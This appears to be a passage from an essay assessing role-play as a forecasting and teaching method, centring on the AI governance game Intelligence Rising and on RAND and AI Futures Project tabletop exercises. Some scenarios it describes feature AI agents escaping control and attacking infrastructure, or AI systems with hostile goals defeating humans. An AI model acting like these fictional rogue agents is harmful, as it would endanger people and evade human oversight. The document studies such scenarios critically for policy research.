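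Duke's problems involve many stakeholders and long time horizons, which puts them far outside these conditions. Green's players had to predict the next decision in a dispute that was already under way. One conflict concerned a steel company's purchase of expensive new plant, but none depended on a technology that nobody had yet built. A role-play about such a technology would depend on the designer's guess about what it could do, and Green's experiments cannot check that guess.

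The list of decisions also helped participants a good deal. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers compiled it after the conflict was over, so it was certain to include the real outcome. Someone forecasting a live crisis can't be sure that their list does. In the pay grievance, the scoring was debatable because two or three of the four options could count as partly correct. Green had five raters judge how useful each option would have been as a forecast, and role-play also scored higher on this measure, 6.6 to 4.3 out of ten.

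The eight conflicts are also a small sample, and they were not chosen at random. Armstrong had warned that researchers may pick cases because the outcome is surprising, which would make ordinary judgement look worse than it is. The table shows signs of this. Unaided judges did much worse than guessing on Artists' Protest and Distribution Channel, as one would expect if the parties did something unusual. Green checked for a bias against game theorists by separating the conflicts they found easy from those they found hard, and role-play cut their errors by nearly half in both groups. This is reassuring about these eight conflicts, but the sample still leaves out unremarkable conflicts that nobody wrote up.

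The best test of role-play is a forecast made before the outcome is known. In early 1982, before American football players and team owners began negotiating over pay, Armstrong had groups role-play the dispute. Sixty percent of the sessions ended in a strike, while 27 percent of people asked for their opinion expected one. He published the prediction in the *Philadelphia Inquirer* that July, and the players later went on strike. A few dozen more forecasts of this kind would do more to settle whether role-play improves forecasts than further argument about past cases.

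### Whether players learn anything

Green did not measure what his players learned, and his results don't imply that they learned much. A group can reach the same decision as a real board without any member understanding why. Wright suggested a test that would bear on this, in which a role-play is stopped shortly before the end and each player predicts the real outcome. Something similar happened by accident in Nurses Dispute, when two groups of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators ran out of time after an hour and a half. Green asked them what would have happened next, and both groups chose the real settlement. Two groups are too few to show that the role-play had taught them this, particularly as most unaided judges also predicted the outcome of that conflict correctly.

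Even players who have seen an accurate forecast may refuse to believe it. In 1999 the New Zealand government split up its remaining state-owned electricity generator, and Contact Energy, a rival company, wanted to know how the new competitors would behave. Its executives played the competitors' managers in a series of trading simulations, but the resulting behaviour seemed so far from sensible that they ignored it. They then tried game theory, which was no help. The company's general manager for electricity trading told Green that the role-play had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

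This is one manager's recollection, and he gave no details of what the simulations had shown. Companies are also unlikely to tell stories about ignored role-plays that turned out to be wrong. But the account is a counterexample to the idea that taking part is enough to change people's minds, because the executives had made the moves themselves and still preferred their earlier beliefs.

The evidence that role-play can change what people do is stronger, though it comes from a distant field. In 1965 Irving Janis and Leon Mann had smokers play patients in a scene with a doctor. According to Armstrong, the participants responded emotionally, and the role-play led to long-term reductions in smoking. The lasting change matters more than the emotional response, which may be gone by the next morning. Even so, a smoker already knows what she ought to do and needs a push to do it, whereas a minister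 who plays a game about energy policy needs to learn which policy would work, and being frightened doesn't help her learn that.

Roles can also distort how players interpret information. Linda Babcock and colleagues gave participants identical material on a legal dispute and told half of them that they would represent the complainant and half the defendant. According to Green, the two groups disagreed about what a fair judgement would be because each interpreted the material in its own favour. This bias is useful in a forecast, since real lawyers have it too, so Armstrong tells organisers to hand out the roles before the description. In teaching, though, someone who has spent the day defending one part of a system may leave with better arguments for that part but without the picture of the whole that Duke hoped for. Organisers who mainly want to teach might do better to give out the facts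 first, or to have players swap sides halfway through.

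## Games about AI governance and what their organisers observed

Unlike Green's role-plays, games about AI governance depend on technology that nobody has built yet. Players act for governments and companies over the next decade or so, and the game's designers have to decide beforehand what AI will be able to do by then and how dangerous it will be. In Intelligence Rising, the best documented of these games, the designers also ran the sessions and later wrote up their observations.

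### From free-form role-play to a charity

The game grew out of a three-person role-play in July 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) took part, and according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, the role-play "did not end well". He and his colleagues ran free-form versions for the next two years. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. Participants chose their own roles and could try anything, and the facilitator decided the outcome. The designers wanted players to be realistic without being too cautious, so about one in ten of a player's actions was supposed to be one they thought the real actor had only a 10 percent chance of taking.

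In one of these games, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. Its scenario ended in 2035 with 17.1 percent unemployment, a mostly contented public living on a basic income, and a small Chinese city about to open on Mars. There was also a powerful new AI system, and insiders' estimates of the chance that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 percent.

Avin and colleagues found it hard to identify patterns in such varied stories. At a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019, they set fixed roles and wrote rules for AI research. During the pandemic, they moved the game online, simplified the research rules and added formal conditions for winning and losing. Technology Strategy Roleplay, a UK charity founded in 2022, now oversees the game. The individual contributors transferred their rights in it to the charity in 2024.

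### One turn of the game

The game has four teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, originally Alphabet and Tencent. By 2025 the companies could also be OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. A turn covers two years and takes about half an hour. A game lasts four to six turns, according to the organisers' slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*.

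Each team has a budget and scores for hard (military), soft and cyber power. A turn begins with negotiation. The American players might seek support for a treaty to limit research, while Alphabet's players ask what they would get in return. Each team then commits to two policy actions without knowing what the others have chosen. An action can be anything the players can describe, such as a recruitment drive, a new law or a cyberattack. One of the two must be public, but the facilitator can resolve the other in secret.

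The teams also assign their "AI talent", a resource representing researchers, data and computing power, to projects on a technology tree. The tree shows which fictional or expected technologies must be developed before others. A team that develops a general language model, for example, gains talent and can then build a product that earns money or an automated propaganda tool that adds soft power. Teams can also do research in secret.

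The facilitator settles the results with six-sided dice, and a five or a six counts as a success. In the 2019 version, a project got one die for each unit of talent, so a project with three units had a 70 percent chance of getting at least one success, which was sometimes all it needed. The facilitator then narrates what has happened in the world, including the "concerns", which are harmful side effects of new AI products that reduce global stability unless somebody deals with them.

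A team wins by keeping one of its scores three points above the next highest for a full turn, or by safely developing a "transformative" AI system at the top of the tree. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if somebody builds such a system without enough safety work. When a team is ready to deploy one, the facilitator normally lets it choose to wait. If the team goes ahead, a final roll determines whether the system is safe.

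### What three facilitators remembered

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Its evidence is the recollections of three facilitators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who had each run between 15 and 20 of the games. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any, gave the others the notes from their own sessions, asked each to list answers to the same questions separately, and then led a discussion in which they grouped the answers.

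This is more careful than asking organisers for their impressions, but the facilitators had filled in a written record for only 17 of the games. They had also been exchanging lessons for years, so, as they acknowledge, their reflections are not independent of one another.

Above all, the organisers remembered races. When research was public, the technology companies almost always began to compete on speed, and in most games governments backed domestic companies. In "quite a few" games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Governments usually acted on problems only after they appeared, and some government players were still working on misinformation when companies were close to transformative AI. Global stability started at seven out of ten and typically fell to two or three by the fourth turn.

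Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. In those games, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity was not.

The facilitators also report that no team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although they offered the choice in almost all games and many of the players already knew about AI risk. That is a strong claim to rest mainly on memory. In one online game, according to a facilitator's summary that the players later published, China won a decisive advantage in cyber power and then spent years checking its AI system before fully deploying it. That game may not be among the 43, and the facilitators might not count it anyway, because China had no rival left to fear. It suggests a narrower finding, that teams don't delay deployment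 while somebody else might deploy first. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also say that players sometimes paused development at an earlier stage, and that this often prevented a catastrophe.

### Which patterns come from the rules

Several of these patterns are close to what the rules prescribe. The table lists some of the facilitators' observations alongside the rules that help produce them and the choices left to the players.

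| Observation | What the rules contribute | What players chose |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments | New products create problems unless governments act early, and each team has two policy actions a turn | Which problems to tackle |
| Teams pile up power | A three-point lead in any one score wins | Which kind of power to build |
| US policy swings more than China's | Dice decide a US election every two turns, and the study describes no equivalent for China | How to play a new president |
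| Nationalising AI companies is easier in China | US attempts must pass extra checks for opposition in Congress or the courts | Whether to try |
| Agreements break down | The facilitator may privately offer each party the chance to defect | Whether to comply |
| Several transformative systems at once end badly | Each team rolls for safety separately, and one failure is enough | Whether to deploy |

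The designers openly say that they built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments took the initiative. Although the designers chose this default, players can still surprise them by governing well, and the facilitators learned something from how rarely this happened.

The last row follows from arithmetic. If two teams deploy in the final turn and each system independently has an 80 percent chance of being safe, both will be safe 64 percent of the time. With three teams, all three will be safe 51 percent of the time. Real AI systems may well carry separate risks that add up in this way, but even a hundred bad endings in the game would not be evidence that they do, because the designers built that assumption into the rules.

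The conditions for winning probably matter most. Teams can all lose together, but the slides describe no shared victory. More than one team can win by safely building transformative AI, but each wins separately. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one side gains only what another loses. A government team that gives up its lead for a treaty may therefore hurt its chances of winning, even if the treaty is wise. Teams also have to assign all their talent every turn. In 2020 Avin and colleagues noted that players kept putting all they had into pursuing more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear. They could have put the talent into safety research instead.

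Other behaviour depended less on the rules. The players acting for the Chinese government and the Chinese company tended to sit together and plan as one team, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. The decision to deploy was also a real choice, but it came on the last turn of a long session, when waiting could hand victory to a rival and a disaster would have no consequences for the players.

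All the conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Most other groups came through word of mouth. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Such players should be more willing than most to delay a dangerous system, which makes their refusal to do so more informative. But they had probably read a lot about AI races and may have been acting out a story they already knew.

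The study's conclusions about China are its weakest. The facilitators saw players portray China as at least as careful about safety as the United States. Over the years, players also became more accepting of China "winning" a race, provided that Western states kept their autonomy. But the sessions record how mostly European and American players imagine China's leader, who never faces an election roll in the game, and the facilitators themselves doubt how accurately players portrayed unfamiliar actors.

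A better candidate for a new idea is the facilitators' view that rival states need to guarantee one another's independence before anyone builds transformative AI. They had often seen good safety work come to nothing because the side that was behind started a war to avoid permanent domination. The published rules don't require such a war but may encourage one, because a team gains nothing when a rival succeeds. Nobody recorded what the facilitators thought about such guarantees before the first game, so it is hard to say how much of the idea came from play.

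Changing one rule at a time would help to separate the players' contribution from the designers'. In 2023 the team introduced a "policy tree" based on recent research into governing advanced AI, which made a similar comparison possible. The 2025 study leaves out the games that used it, which keeps the 43 games comparable. But the facilitators thought that government players acted late partly because they struggled to invent good policies, and the omitted games could help test this. If players with the policy tree acted earlier, that would support the explanation; if they were just as late, the cause is more likely to be the turn structure or what the players wanted.

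### A guess that turned out well

The designers also chose the pace of AI progress in the game. They set it faster than their own median estimates, partly to make players consider that progress might be quicker than they expected, and partly so that the politics of the final turns would still look familiar. In 2020 Avin and colleagues listed this as a limitation and said they pointed out the bias in every debriefing. Five years later Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that, "to our chagrin", the accelerated pace had turned out to be more accurate.

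This supports the technology tree but not role-play as a forecasting method, because the designers had fixed the pace of progress before play began. They also missed a good deal. They had not specifically anticipated ChatGPT, and they gave the main roles to large companies, although start-ups produced many of the best systems. If real progress had been slow, the same sessions would have given players the same vivid sense of speed and misled them.

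Players sometimes corrected the model. The designers added separate rules for computing power because a participant asked for them, and fights over computer chips became a regular part of the game. A fully rule-driven game would have given players less opportunity to make such corrections.

### The missing evaluation

The facilitators believe the game can change players' minds considerably. In their experience, players come to take rapid change seriously, pay more attention to cybersecurity and become humbler about planning when other people have plans of their own. They present these as impressions from during and just after play, and they promise a separate study based on surveys and interviews. CSER also describes surveys of participants before and after the game and says publications will follow shortly. None seems to have appeared by December 2026.

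Such surveys would show whether players' beliefs had changed, but not whether they had become more accurate. One of the game's stated purposes is to make transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like members of the Trump administration to play so that they realise that developing AI responsibly requires some coordination. He may be right about coordination, but players could just as easily pick up the designers' mistakes. To tell whether players had learned something true, the surveys would need questions whose answers don't depend on the game, such as how export controls work or what a company must disclose under existing law.

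### Other AI exercises

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew on wargames, trend extrapolation and expert feedback to write *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI. The group had held about 25 tabletop exercises, which are discussion-based games lasting hours. In these exercises, a participant plays the AI systems, whose goals are drawn at random from a set that includes friendly and hostile ones.

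One player has described two sessions with different starting points. In the first, the designers made the US government unusually worried about AI and unusually competent. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the designers gave those qualities to China's government instead, and the AIs won easily. Two sessions are weak evidence, but the difference in outcomes is consistent with China having less leverage over the leading AI companies.

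RAND, an American research organisation, runs a much larger programme. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of sessions. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, though definitions vary.) In a typical session, 10 to 16 people discuss a crisis for two hours, often in the roles of senior officials who advise the US president. RAND writes both halves of the crisis in advance, so the players' advice does not change what happens next. The fixed script makes the sessions easy to repeat, but they are closer to a structured group interview than to Intelligence Rising.

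*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A cyberattack through vehicles, drones, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The organisers asked which judgements the players needed to make, which capabilities they lacked and which plans they wished they had.

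The players' main request was for a way to identify the attacker quickly, which was almost inevitable because the scenario withheld the attacker's identity. They reasoned that if China was responsible, they would want to mobilise forces around Taiwan, but if the AI was acting alone, they would want China's help in shutting down networks. They could not easily do both, so an early mistake would be hard to undo. They disagreed about whether to encourage citizens to destroy dangerous machines, since people might wreck equipment the response depended on.

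*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, which concerns a race, as Intelligence Rising does. China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then asks for government help because it believes it has built AGI. Players who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The rules of Intelligence Rising largely settle whether to race, because any team that safely builds transformative AI wins. Some of the racing that its facilitators saw may therefore come from that rule, and real governments may be as divided as RAND's players were.

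*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions that RAND's European branch ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 serving senior officials acting as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model funded by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a rival model that has the same abilities and that anyone can download appears, so pressure on a single developer no longer works. The officials spent much of their time debating whether they were facing a national crisis. They wanted to agree on thresholds in advance and to have their own experts who could test a model without relying on its developer.

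These requests are plausible, and they come from people who might have to manage such a crisis, but they are not evidence that the measures would help. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions on an AI-designed virus, held with 119 participants, that have the same limitation. The players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance, which most people would want after a two-hour pandemic exercise. Rich Girven of RAND writes that the exercises "inject structured feedback" into a speculative area of policy, but this feedback comes from other participants, who have not lived through the crisis either.

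Governments are taking part in these exercises. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, CIGI's report on the exercise, urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, but describes its findings as preliminary. Neither the Robot Insurgency report nor the published summaries of the other exercises name a government decision that changed because of a game. Officials may have reasons not to disclose such changes, and some of the reports are only months old.

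Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again, perhaps with players who can trace the attack quickly or with better protected infrastructure. If players who could trace the attack quickly still could not agree on a response, faster attribution would look less valuable than the first four groups believed.
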